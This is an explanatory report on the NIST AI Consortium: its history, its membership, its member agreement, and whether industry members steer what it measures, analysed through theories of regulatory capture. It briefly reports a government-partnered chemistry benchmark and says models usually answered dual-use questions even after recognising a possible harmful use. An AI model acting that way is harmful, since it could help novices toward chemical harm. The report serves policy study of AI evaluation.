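# Industry membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and its effect on what gets measured

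## What the consortium is and how it came about

The NIST AI Consortium is a group of companies, universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies that work with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on ways to measure artificial intelligence. NIST launched it in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute Consortium and gave it its present name in May 2026. Its members include firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as banks, defence contractors, consultancies, university departments and advocacy groups. Many members make money from building, selling or auditing AI. It is unclear whether this membership has affected which properties of AI systems NIST and its partners try to measure.

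### NIST and its reliance on outsiders

NIST is a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. It helps keep the country's official time, sells reference samples that laboratories use to check their instruments, and writes technical guidelines. It also coordinates the federal government's work on AI standards.

Congress has given NIST research and advisory functions, but no authority to ban a product, fine a company or demand a test. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), the Federal Register notice in which NIST called for members, cites as its legal basis the statute under which federal laboratories sign research agreements with outsiders, along with provisions that define NIST's own functions. NIST's best-known AI publication, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is voluntary, and a company can follow only part of it. NIST guidance becomes binding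 only when someone with other powers adopts it, for instance when a legislature writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract.

NIST cannot order companies to help with its AI work, so it has to ask. When it announced the call for members, NIST (2023) said it expected to "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" in carrying out its new AI tasks. In the call, it asked for expertise in fields as different as psychometrics and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), as well as models, data, products, infrastructure and rooms for workshops. A later fact sheet, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (NIST, 2025), lists the "input and needs expressed by U.S. industry" among the drivers of the agency's AI work, alongside mandates from Congress and orders from the President. NIST's declared policy is therefore to listen to firms, and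 it would do so even if the consortium did not exist.

NIST also does its own measurement work. Its Information Technology Laboratory runs evaluation programmes, including Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which provides resources for organisations to evaluate their systems. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency added a platform that supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas.

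### The institute tests models, the consortium gathers organisations

People easily confuse the consortium with the AI Safety Institute because the two shared a name and were at first housed together. The Commerce Department announced the institute on 1 November 2023, at an international summit on AI safety in Britain. NIST called for consortium members a day later, describing the consortium as a core element of the institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, judged that CAISI kept more or less the same primary role of evaluating the capabilities and weaknesses of AI systems and serving as industry's main point of contact in government.

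CAISI has staff who test particular models. NIST's list of CAISI news includes their April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing models before release. CAISI also chairs a task force of federal agencies on AI and national security.

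The consortium, by contrast, brings organisations together to work on methods. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* gives approved wording that members may use about it, including the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Slides that NIST (2026) showed to its advisory committee in March 2026 make the division between this work and model testing fairly clear. CAISI got access to unreleased models, and permission to try to break their safeguards, through separate memoranda with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The slides list the consortium in another row, among the research agreements through which CAISI gets private benchmarks and proprietary data.

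If the consortium does little testing for dangerous capabilities, industry influence may not be the reason, since NIST does that testing separately.

### From the call for members to the planned restart

The call of 2 November 2023 followed President Biden's executive order on AI, signed three days earlier, which gave NIST a list of tasks. NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by 15 January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium on 8 February 2024, with more than 200 members. NIST described it as the largest collection of test and evaluation teams yet established.

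Members met in person for the first time on 7 December 2024, at the University of Maryland. They presented work on a template for reporting how an organisation manages AI risks, on ways to evaluate whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, and on safeguards against deliberate misuse. NIST's account of the meeting, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, also says that the consortium was closed to new members and that NIST expected to take applications again in 2025.

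No such reopening happened that year. The Trump administration took office in January 2025, and according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the institute narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office. In July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST convene the consortium, but little else became public. By March 2026 NIST was using the new name on the consortium's web page, but its slides from that month listed a "re-envisioned" consortium as still to come.

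On 29 May 2026, NIST formally renamed the consortium, widened its scope, announced six task groups and invited new members. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amended agreement, and NIST (2026) expected to review new applications about twice a year. At the end of July, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest in August 2026".

It is hard to tell from outside whether they did. There seems to have been no public announcement of a restart between August and early December 2026. On 20 October NIST updated both its list of members and its application page, which still invites letters of interest. NIST now describes the aim on the application page as a measurement science for "super intelligence". This almost certainly reflects a change in terminology rather than a new mission. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal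 agencies* that an executive order in September required all federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

FedScoop wrote in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* that NIST had not publicly shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too strong for 2024, given the published account of the December meeting, but it fits the year and a half that followed. NIST had promised in 2023 that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", and the phrase was still on its web page in March 2026. On the October application page, NIST repeats most of the sentence that contained the phrase but leaves the phrase out, and it promises the complete list of activities only to members.

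### How many members

NIST has published several totals, which at first sight do not agree.

| Date | Total | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | more than 200 | launch announcement, NIST |
| December 2024 | more than 290 | account of the first plenary, NIST |
| June 2025 | over 290 | fact sheet, NIST |
| March 2026 | 290+ | slides for the advisory committee, NIST |
| March 2026 | more than 280 | consortium web page, NIST |
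| May 2026 | more than 280 | renaming announcement, NIST |
| October 2026 | 190 (a count of the entries) | list of members, NIST |

The launch figure is rounded, since the inaugural list from NIST (2024) has about 225 entries. Membership grew during 2024, presumably as NIST admitted more of the 600 applicants, who remained eligible after the launch. The figures of 280 and 290 need not conflict, because a body with 291 members has more than 280. NIST may have been repeating an older count, or a few members may have left.

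NIST does not explain the drop to 190, and the true number is slightly lower because a few universities appear twice on the October list. The most likely cause of the drop is the amended agreement. NIST sent drafts to original members whose agreements were still active, and the list may now show only those that have signed, plus newcomers. In that case, some of the missing organisations have left for good and others have not yet signed. Newcomers are also hard to identify. Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Oracle and SpaceXAI (which does business as X.AI) are on the October list and were not on the inaugural one, but any of them could have joined in 2024, when the consortium was growing.

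### Four kinds of measurement work

Metrology is the science of measurement. It studies what a measurement means, how precise it is, and whether someone else would get the same result. For AI, one metrological question is how much a model's score on a test changes when the evaluator rewords the questions or runs the test again. If a test's scores vary by ten points between runs, it cannot support a claim that one model beats another by five.

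Interoperability work produces common terms, formats, metrics or protocols so that organisations can use one another's systems and results. For example, if developers agreed on one file format for recording a model's answers and their grades, a university could load a company's results and regrade them without rebuilding the company's software.

Conformity work is meant to let an organisation show that it, or its product, meets stated requirements. For example, the reporting template that members presented in December 2024 gives a company a standard form for showing a customer how it has handled the risks in NIST's guidance on generative AI.

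A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that could cause severe harm. CAISI assesses models for such abilities in the cyber, chemical and biological domains. For example, an evaluator might give a model software with a hidden flaw and see whether the model can find the flaw and write a working attack.

These categories overlap, and a single test can fall under all four. For example, a dangerous-capability evaluation might include questions about why a laboratory procedure with a virus failed, to learn whether a new model could help a would-be attacker past such obstacles. A statistician who asks how many questions the set needs, or whether a high score predicts real help in the laboratory, is doing metrology. If several laboratories agree on how to ask and mark the questions so that their scores are comparable, they are doing interoperability work. If a buyer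 accepts only models that score below some limit, the same questions become a conformity check. A task group's title is therefore weak evidence of its agenda. To identify the agenda, one has to look at what property the group is trying to measure and who will use the result.

### The question, and what could answer it

The question is whether the consortium's membership has changed what gets measured, compared with what NIST would otherwise have chosen. "What gets measured" here means the measurement agenda, the set of questions about AI systems for which a body chooses to develop tests, metrics or guidance. An agenda can shift because the available hours go to one question instead of another, even if no one falsifies a result or blocks a study.

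The consortium's effect is hard to isolate because nobody can observe what NIST would have done without it. The nearest substitute is what NIST wanted before anyone had joined. Its November 2023 notice asked for "interoperable" techniques and metrics, and for benchmarks of AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm. Interoperability work in the consortium of 2026 therefore doesn't prove that members put it there. A decline in the work on harmful capabilities would need explaining, but members would not be the only possible cause. The presidency changed hands in January 2025, less than a year after the launch, and the new administration had its own views on what NIST should do. Firms can also press NIST through other channels, such as public comments or their direct dealings with CAISI.

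Several kinds of evidence bear on whether industry membership affects what gets measured. Theories of regulation and standard-setting give reasons to expect the work to shift towards what firms want, and suggest where the shift would show. The agreement that members sign establishes who has the formal power to choose the work. A count of the members shows which interests are represented, but not who takes part or who persuades whom. The task lists of 2023 and 2026 help with timing, because a change that closely follows a presidential order is stronger evidence of White House influence than of members' influence. Published products show where the effort went in the end, and firms' written requests to NIST can be compared with what the agency then did. Evidence also comes from comparable standards bodies, especially where researchers have been able to study participation and decisions of a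 kind that NIST does not publish for the consortium.

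## Why a member-based measurement body might favour what firms want

Most theories of industry influence are about regulators, which can forbid things and fine people. NIST can do neither, so the theories need some adjustment to fit the consortium. The best known, George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), argues that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The industry may want money from the state, barriers against new competitors, curbs on substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers) or fixed prices. The consortium can't provide any of these, but it can offer firms common tools that they would otherwise have to build themselves, and the reputation of a government laboratory.

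The claim about the consortium is therefore narrower than Stigler's. It concerns agenda capture, in which a public body's choice of questions shifts towards the interests of those it works with, whether or not anyone intends it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture more strictly, requiring that an industry knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. Agenda capture is easier to find and less damning. Well-meaning engineers could cause it by each working on what their employer needs.

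### Who gains enough to take part

Stigler built on the work of Mancur Olson, an economist who explained why people with a shared interest often fail to act on it. Olson's dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all get higher prices from a tariff on imported crops. A farmer who pays nothing towards the lobbying still gets the higher price if the tariff passes, and one farmer's dues are very unlikely to decide whether it does. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money, and if enough farmers do the same, nobody lobbies.

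The size of the group matters a great deal. If an industry has only a few large firms, one of them may gain so much that it pays for the whole effort. With a few dozen firms, none would pay alone, but each notices when another stops contributing, so they can bargain. In a group of thousands, nobody notices when one member stops. Olson (1965) argues in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people in such a group contribute only under compulsion or in return for a "selective incentive", something that non-contributors do not get. American doctors, for instance, joined their medical association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and the association's political power was a by-product.

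Single industries are often small enough to organise without such help. The typical metal-products trade association that Olson cites had between 24 and 50 members. Consumers and taxpayers number in the millions, and most belong to no organisation that works mainly for them. In ProMarket's (2021) summary of the step from Olson to Stigler, the small group of producers solves its collective action problem and the consumers do not. Stigler added that voters have little reason even to learn about a policy that costs each of them a few dollars.

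In one test of the theory, Stigler compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher in states where farms had more trucks, and lower where railways carried freight over short distances and so faced the most competition from trucks. Limits were also higher where the roads were better, as one would expect if states were trying to protect their roads. These are only correlations across 48 states, but they suggest that organised interests and the public interest can both influence the same technical rule.

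The farmers' problem is extreme for tests of dangerous capabilities. If a test keeps a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, nearly everyone benefits, but hardly anyone benefits enough to spend a month working on the test. Advocacy groups exist partly to fill this gap, and some are members of the consortium. They have to pay for the work out of donations, though, while a firm can treat it as an ordinary business cost.

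### An example with invented figures

Suppose a consortium has room for two projects. The first is a common template for documenting AI systems, which 100 firms would write together. The second is a test of whether a new model can help with a biological attack, which needs access and staff that only the model's developer can supply. All the figures below are invented.

| | Template | Dangerous-capability test |
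| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms that do the work | 100 | 1 |
| Cost to each firm | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Benefit to each firm | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Net result for each firm | gain of $30,000 | loss of $1.8 million |
| Benefit to the public | none | $20 million |
| Net result for everyone | gain of $3 million | gain of $18.2 million |

The test is worth about six times as much as the template, yet volunteers choose the template. This can happen without anyone opposing the test, because the developer has better uses for $2 million. The template's benefit is also easier to see. A firm can find the $50,000 in its own budget, whereas the $20 million is an estimate of harm that may never occur, and experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a hundred.

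The template also has a free-rider problem, because NIST would presumably publish it and any firm could then use it. Suppose half of the $50,000 comes from using a common template, and the other half goes only to firms that helped write it and could make it match the records they already keep. A firm that doesn't take part then gains $25,000, while one that does gains $30,000 after costs, so taking part is slightly better. If the participants' share were worth $15,000 instead of $25,000, each firm would do better to wait for the others, and the template might never get written. So the fact that firms want templates is not quite enough to predict that they will write them. The most likely volunteers are firms with a private stake in the details, such as an assurance firm that hopes to sell audits based on the template.

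If the government pays $1.9 million of the cost of the test, the developer has a reason to agree, because it spends $100,000 and gains $200,000. The government can also give it a reason without a grant. If a federal department announces that it will buy only from developers that have taken the test, and its contract would bring a profit of $4 million, the developer comes out $2.2 million ahead. Alternatively, the government could run the test with its own staff and ask the developer only for access.

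An official who cared only about the public interest might therefore leave the template to volunteers and give the test to paid government staff, which is roughly how NIST divides the work between the consortium and CAISI. So agenda capture and sensible planning can produce much the same list of consortium projects, and the list alone is not enough to determine which one shaped it.

### What firms know, and who comes to the meetings

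In practice, NIST staff also choose what gets measured, and they depend on firms for much of what they know. The example leaves this out because it assumes NIST only waits to see who volunteers.

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) studied this dependence at agencies that write binding rules in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. Wagner uses "information capture" to mean that one side gains control of a rule through an excess of information. The law requires the agency to consider everything it receives and sets no limit on length. As the volume grows, groups with little money stop reading it, and the agency hears mostly from the firms that remain. The firms may not have intended this. The mechanism probably matters less for the consortium, because firms have little reason to sue over voluntary guidance and NIST can set aside a long memo more easily than a regulator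 can.

Wagner also describes an "information symbiosis", which fits the consortium better. Officials need facts that only firms have, so they go to the firms before settling what to propose. One official at the US Environmental Protection Agency said that without this help the agency would be "writing rules that are ridiculous". In a preliminary study of the agency's rules on hazardous air pollutants, Wagner and colleagues found that it had recorded an average of 153 contacts with industry per rule before publishing a proposal, compared with 0.7 with public interest groups. These counts show whom officials talked to while they were still deciding what the problem was, but not how much influence those contacts had.

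AI developers hold unreleased models, logs of how customers use their products and records of what went wrong. If they share the logs but withhold the records of failures, a working group can study only the logs. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reports that some analysts had a similar worry about the American, British and Japanese institutes. They thought the institutes' closeness to industry was productive but might affect their impartiality.

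Officials may also come to think like the firms, a process that Engstrom (2013) calls the "creeping colonization of ideas". James Kwak gives the fullest account in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), which argues that regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, regard as having higher status, or know socially. Some of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers gave some players the title of "star" after a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak also describes a visit by a team from the new consumer protection agency to a large financial institution in 2010. When an executive mistook someone there for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but in fact worked for a bank regulator.

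Something like this could plausibly happen among engineers who went to the same universities and attend the same conferences, but it is hard to show. Kwak concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that regulatory decisions always have more causes than are needed to explain them, so one can rarely prove that a shared outlook was the one that mattered. A shared outlook also need not favour industry. Kwak contrasts bank supervisors with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom presumably joined to protect the environment. NIST's scientists may think of themselves first as metrologists, and prefer questions they can answer precisely to those that firms or the public want answered.

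Finally, the way committees work may favour firms. Büthe (2010) explains in *Standards for Global Markets* that standards bodies usually leave drafting to small groups of technical experts who work by consensus, and that non-commercial interests tend to be underrepresented in these bodies. Small groups matter in large organisations generally. Olson cites a study of a large bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that did not averaged 14. In a consortium of 280 organisations, much could depend on which six or seven people write the draft. Consensus also favours uncontroversial work, such as a glossary, over a test that might embarrass a member and so give it a reason to object.

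Wealth alone may not decide who prevails in such groups. Büthe and Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers*, found that a country's influence in international standard-setting depended on whether its own standards bodies could supply information in time and present a single position, not on its economic power. Their finding concerns countries, but if it also holds for firms, a company that sends the same two engineers to every meeting may have more influence than a richer competitor that sends nobody. Büthe and Mattli describe the process as political, although "the politics are conducted in technical language" (*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy*, The Regulatory Review, 2011). An advocacy group that cannot afford a specialist who knows that language will struggle to take part.

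### Reasons to doubt the theory

Capture is a popular explanation that people often accept on thin evidence. A critic in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses of Stigler's article. Stigler's own data on occupational licensing were mixed, and more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant. Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars have too often accepted a good story in place of proof. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation at all, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation without eliminating them. If industry does influence the consortium's agenda, the result could easily be weak capture, where the consortium produces a useful template but neglects something more urgent.

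The theory also tends to treat industry as one party. A bank that buys a chatbot wants to know how often it invents facts, but the company selling it may prefer that nobody publish the figure. An assurance firm earns more when customers demand more checks, but its clients have to pay for them. Olson thought particular industries organise well but business as a whole does not, and the consortium's membership looks more like business as a whole. Its breadth could also dilute the power of the largest firms. Stigler noticed something similar in the oil import quotas of 1959, where the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest received 3.8 per cent.

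Diluting each firm's influence stops any one of them from imposing a project that the others dislike, but it doesn't stop projects that most of them like. Although a model developer and a bank disagree about many things, both would be glad to fill in fewer questionnaires. A broad membership may therefore favour the template more than a narrow membership would.

A more serious objection is that frontier developers may want the government to test for dangerous capabilities. Customers have good reason to distrust a developer's tests of its own model, and a result from a government laboratory might reassure them. In the example above, if a good result brought in $3 million of extra profit, the developer's loss of $1.8 million would become a gain of $1.2 million, so it would volunteer for testing without a subsidy.

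A developer might also want tests because they burden its rivals. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's point that large, established firms can afford to prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar claim about limits on cotton dust in factories. Large firms stopped asking for changes once they had paid to comply, supposedly because the cost now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because of inertia or public support.

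Finally, mild oversight can prevent harsher oversight. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He thought the commission satisfied the "popular clamor" for supervision while supervising very little. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have often cited as proof of capture, records only what one interested observer expected.

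These motives weaken the prediction that firms will avoid dangerous-capability work, but they do not imply that the work will be good. A developer that wants to reassure customers needs a test that outsiders believe. One that wants to hold back rivals will prefer a test they cannot afford, and one that fears harsher rules may prefer an easy test. Industry influence could therefore affect how a test is designed as well as whether it exists.

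Interoperability work can also help with assessing risk. Suppose one laboratory gives a model ten attempts at each task and counts any success, while another allows a single attempt. The first will report a higher success rate for the same model. Until the two agree on a method and a way of recording results, nobody can use their results to tell which of two models is more dangerous. A common format that firms want for commercial reasons might therefore be what is needed to compare risks, provided that someone goes on to make the comparison.

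### Predictions that the evidence could contradict

Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from it towards industry, and evidence that industry intended the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Agenda capture does not require intent, but the other requirements still apply. NIST's plans of November 2023 are a rough substitute for an account of the public interest, since they predate the consortium's members. If members' interests have shaped the consortium's agenda, one would expect the following.

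1. Members, or committees of members, have the power to choose projects or to block them. An agreement that leaves the choice to NIST would count against this. Any influence would then have to work through information, a shared outlook or the supply of volunteers.

2. Firms with a commercial stake in formats and compliance do most of the drafting, whatever the full list of members looks like. It would count against this if universities and advocacy groups led as many task groups as firms did, or wrote as much of the text.

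3. Projects that save their participants money survive, and dangerous-capability work shrinks unless the government pays for it or requires it. The clearest contrary evidence would be a test for severe harms that members kept going at their own expense. A transfer of such work to CAISI would settle little, because NIST might have made it for good reasons of its own.

4. The agenda changes gradually, as some groups fill up and others empty, or soon after firms ask for a change. A sudden change soon after a presidential order would count against this, especially if the membership had stayed much the same, as NIST's totals suggest it did between December 2024 and June 2025.

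5. The agenda moves towards what firms have requested in writing, and further in that direction than NIST had already planned to go. If the large developers asked for government tests of dangerous capabilities and the consortium dropped that work anyway, their influence would be a poor explanation.

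## Who decides: the agreement that members sign

An organisation joins the consortium by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST. Federal laboratories use these contracts to do joint research with companies, universities and other outsiders. NIST's template for the AI consortium dates from December 2023, two months before the agency announced the first members. The template is the best public evidence on whether members can choose the consortium's projects or block them. Its terms let them do neither, but projects need people, data and sometimes models, and NIST relies on members for much of this.

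### What the contract gives to members and to NIST

Members pay $1,000 a year and agree to contribute expertise. They choose working groups from a list in the contract's appendix, give feedback on the work, and can sit on steering committees. A NIST official called the Consortium Manager has final authority over assignments and decisions.

| Matter | What a member can do | What NIST can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
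| Admission | propose a role, expertise and products | accept or decline |
| Working groups | choose which to join | make the final assignment |
| Choice of projects | give feedback, sit on a steering committee | make the final decision |
| Joint results | check them for proprietary information for 30 days | publish first |
| Changes to the contract | sign or refuse | end the membership of anyone who refuses |

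The fee is too small to give members any influence over NIST. If all 290 organisations that belonged in late 2024 had paid it, NIST would have received $290,000 a year. CAISI alone gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Members' larger expense is staff time. Lending a working group an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, for one day a week, costs $40,000, or forty times the fee. A large company can absorb this, but a small advocacy group may have only one person with the right training.

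NIST cannot use the contract to correct this imbalance, because the statute behind CRADAs lets a federal laboratory share its staff, equipment and buildings with a partner but not pay the partner. NIST therefore cannot reimburse the advocacy group for its engineer, or cover most of a developer's bill for a $2 million test of dangerous capabilities. It would need some other legal authority to make those payments.

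The admission rules do not ensure a balanced membership either. In its November 2023 notice, NIST promised to select applicants with complete letters of interest on a first-come, first-served basis, and it kept that rule in 2026. NIST screens applicants but has announced no quota for universities or advocacy groups.

### NIST can refuse a project but cannot make members do one

Suppose the Consortium Manager wants one group to write a documentation template and another to design a test of biological capabilities. Sixty members choose the template, while only four, none of which employs a virologist, choose the test. The manager has final authority and can turn members away from the template group or cancel the template, but cannot supply the missing virologist. A company that the manager moves to the biology group against its wishes can send a junior employee or nobody. The Consortium would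 probably finish the template and produce no test, even though NIST made every formal decision.

Data and models raise a similar difficulty, because NIST can use only what applicants offer. Applicants tell NIST which products, data and other capabilities they would bring, and NIST does not guarantee that it will use them. A developer might offer access to a chatbot already on sale, but not to a version without safeguards. A working group could then study how often the chatbot refuses dangerous requests, but it would learn much less about what the model could do for someone who got round the refusals. CAISI is better placed to study this, because developers frequently give it models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's announcement of the May 2026 testing agreements.

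If the Consortium Manager nearly always accepts a steering committee's advice, the committee decides in practice, but there seems to be no public record of how often the manager overrules one. Members' ordinary feedback probably has less influence than a committee's advice. Anyone can comment on a draft once NIST releases it for comment, but members can comment earlier, while colleagues are still deciding what the project is about. Wagner's counts of industry contacts at the Environmental Protection Agency covered this same early stage.

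One of the 2026 task groups gives members a more direct part in setting the agenda. NIST has asked the AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods Task Group to identify and prioritise gaps in the science of AI evaluation, using input from different sectors and types of organisation. NIST can ignore the resulting priorities, but they would be an obvious starting point for the next round of projects. If most participants come from firms, firms could influence the agenda considerably without any formal right to set it.

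Members must name in their contracts everyone who takes part, including people who help only temporarily or never deal with NIST directly. Anyone who joins a member's team later cannot take part until NIST returns a signed amendment. This rule slightly favours organisations that can list a large team at the start. It also gives NIST a list of names that could be used to estimate what share of the labour comes from firms, but NIST does not seem to have published the list.

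### Where NIST's own priorities come from

NIST has final authority, but that does not mean its scientists set the direction. On its application page, NIST warns that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities" and says it chose some subject areas because of domestic priorities. NIST's May 2026 notice revising the scope of the research cites a January 2025 executive order and the White House's AI Action Plan.

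NIST can change the consortium's priorities by amending the contract. It amended the description of the work in March 2025 and sent out another amendment in 2026. In its May 2026 notice, NIST wrote that existing members "may be asked" to sign, but in a press release the same day it said that they must. NIST can end the membership of an organisation that refuses, so members have to choose between accepting the new direction and leaving.

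Each member signs its own contract, so a member that objects cannot stop the others from signing. If many members refused, especially the largest developers, they would put real pressure on NIST, but the public cannot tell whether refusals contributed to the shorter list of members in October 2026.

The contract is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the capture claim, in which firms outvote everyone else. A president can change what gets measured much more easily than a company can.

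### Publication and ownership of results

NIST publishes the consortium's collective results first, after members have had 30 days to check them for proprietary information. Read narrowly, this check lets a firm protect trade secrets but not suppress a result because it is embarrassing. The two reasons could be hard to separate. Suppose a bank gives a working group its records of how often a chatbot misinformed customers about their accounts. The failure rate embarrasses the bank, but the bank could also argue that the figures would show competitors how much business the chatbot handles. NIST might leave the figures out to avoid a quarrel, or because it hopes to get more data from the bank next year.

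The order of publication gives NIST some power over members. It prevents a company from publishing a flattering account of joint work before anyone else can comment. It also forces a university team that did most of the work to wait if NIST is slow, which may be one reason the consortium has published so little.

Members also give up intellectual property rights in the joint work. In an ordinary CRADA, a company can usually choose an exclusive licence, within an agreed field, to inventions that the laboratory's staff make during the project. Consortium members have no such rights, so they cannot help write a testing method and then charge others for using it.

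The same rule may affect what members bring to the consortium. A company loses little by sharing its ideas for a documentation template, which is more useful to it if others adopt it too, but it could lose a lot by sharing a bank of difficult test questions that it paid experts to write and hopes to sell. So the contract may lead the consortium towards common formats, even if NIST and most members would prefer better tests. Because this effect would come from the terms of membership, a different set of members might well respond in the same way.

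### Why the testing of particular models is outside the consortium

Article 4.6 of the template excludes testing specific models for national security concerns from the consortium's work, but not work on how to test. A working group could write questions about dangerous chemistry, agree on how to mark the answers and study whether the scores are reliable. Using those questions to find out whether a new OpenAI model was a threat would be a job for the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI.

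The institute has done this testing under separate agreements with developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum that provided for access to its major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI built on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to fit the new administration's directives. They also allowed testing in classified settings. By then, according to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models' hacking abilities. In the autumn CAISI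 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October it still had a role in testing models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

NIST wrote article 4.6 before it announced any members, so it is hard to argue that members pushed this testing out of the consortium. Some companies may have asked for such a clause in the autumn of 2023, but that would have been ordinary lobbying, which they could have done without a consortium.

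NIST also had good reasons to keep the testing separate. Neither OpenAI nor Google is likely to give its unreleased models to a working group that includes the other. The consortium is open to foreign organisations, whose staff could not normally attend a classified test. And because the consortium is supposed to publish its joint results, it is poorly suited to tests that might reveal that a particular model gives good advice on nerve agents.

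The division may still suit developers. Each deals with one small government office, and no university or advocacy group takes part. If the office agrees to keep a result confidential, other consortium members may never learn that the test took place. So article 4.6 is compatible with industry influence, but it is not evidence that membership was the cause.

Article 4.6 also cannot explain a decline in work on methods. A month before the date of the template, NIST had asked for benchmarks of capabilities that could cause harm, and the article does not exclude such benchmarks. If the consortium later did less of this work, this may be because NIST chose to do it elsewhere.

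Such work has been done elsewhere at least once. In February 2025 the institute announced a separate CRADA with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and evaluation systems. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The questions are about procedures that could have good or harmful uses and are meant to show how much a model would help a novice. Scale tried them on about 30 models. The best answered roughly 67 per cent correctly, and models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a harmful use.

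Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, told FedScoop that the idea of a partnership came out of the company's dealings with the institute, and that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked where to begin. He added that Scale could build similar tests in any other field the government cared about. A company with something to sell thus helped to start the work, which is a form of industry influence, though here it produced a dangerous-capability evaluation. Scale also keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. This secrecy would be hard to maintain among 280 organisations, so some work on methods may move outside the consortium for practical reasons.

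Since then the testing has moved further from the consortium and closer to the President. In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News cited two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Some critics feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings out of deference to the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring it more prominence and money. If the critics are right, industry is more likely to influence dangerous-capability testing through the White House than through membership of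 the consortium.

### What members may say in public

At the launch in February 2024, many members announced in press releases that they had joined, often with a comment from an executive. The rules of July 2026 limit members to one short statement about the consortium, according to NIST's answers to their questions about the amended agreement. They may state that they are collaborating with NIST on a new measurement science, and they must add that NIST neither evaluates commercial products under the consortium nor endorses them. Asked whether a member may write on LinkedIn that it is excited to belong, NIST answers that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take action if it learns of any.

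Members may share posts about the consortium only if NIST published them first. A member that wants to publish an opinion article, however, can send the draft to the consortium's staff, who arrange for NIST's public affairs office to review and clear it.

Part of this is routine. NIST has similar wording about evaluation and endorsement in a template for its cybersecurity centre, and a company could otherwise use its membership to suggest that the government has approved its product. But the agreement could ban endorsement claims and still let members describe the work. A member could explain which projects its task group had rejected, and why, without mentioning a product.

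The November 2023 promise that the work would be "open and transparent" was vague. NIST may have meant that any qualified organisation could join and that the results would eventually be public. The 2023 template more or less fits that reading, although outsiders depend on NIST's timing because the agency must publish first. On a more demanding reading, outsiders should be able to see how the consortium chooses its projects. The 2026 rules make this much harder, because members cannot freely describe what NIST has not published.

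Because of these rules, a lack of public complaints from members since July 2026 is weak evidence either way about whether they are content. A researcher at a member university who thinks that companies dominate a task group is supposed to send NIST the text of any article that says so before publishing it. The university might well advise against making the criticism, since NIST decides whether the university stays in the consortium.

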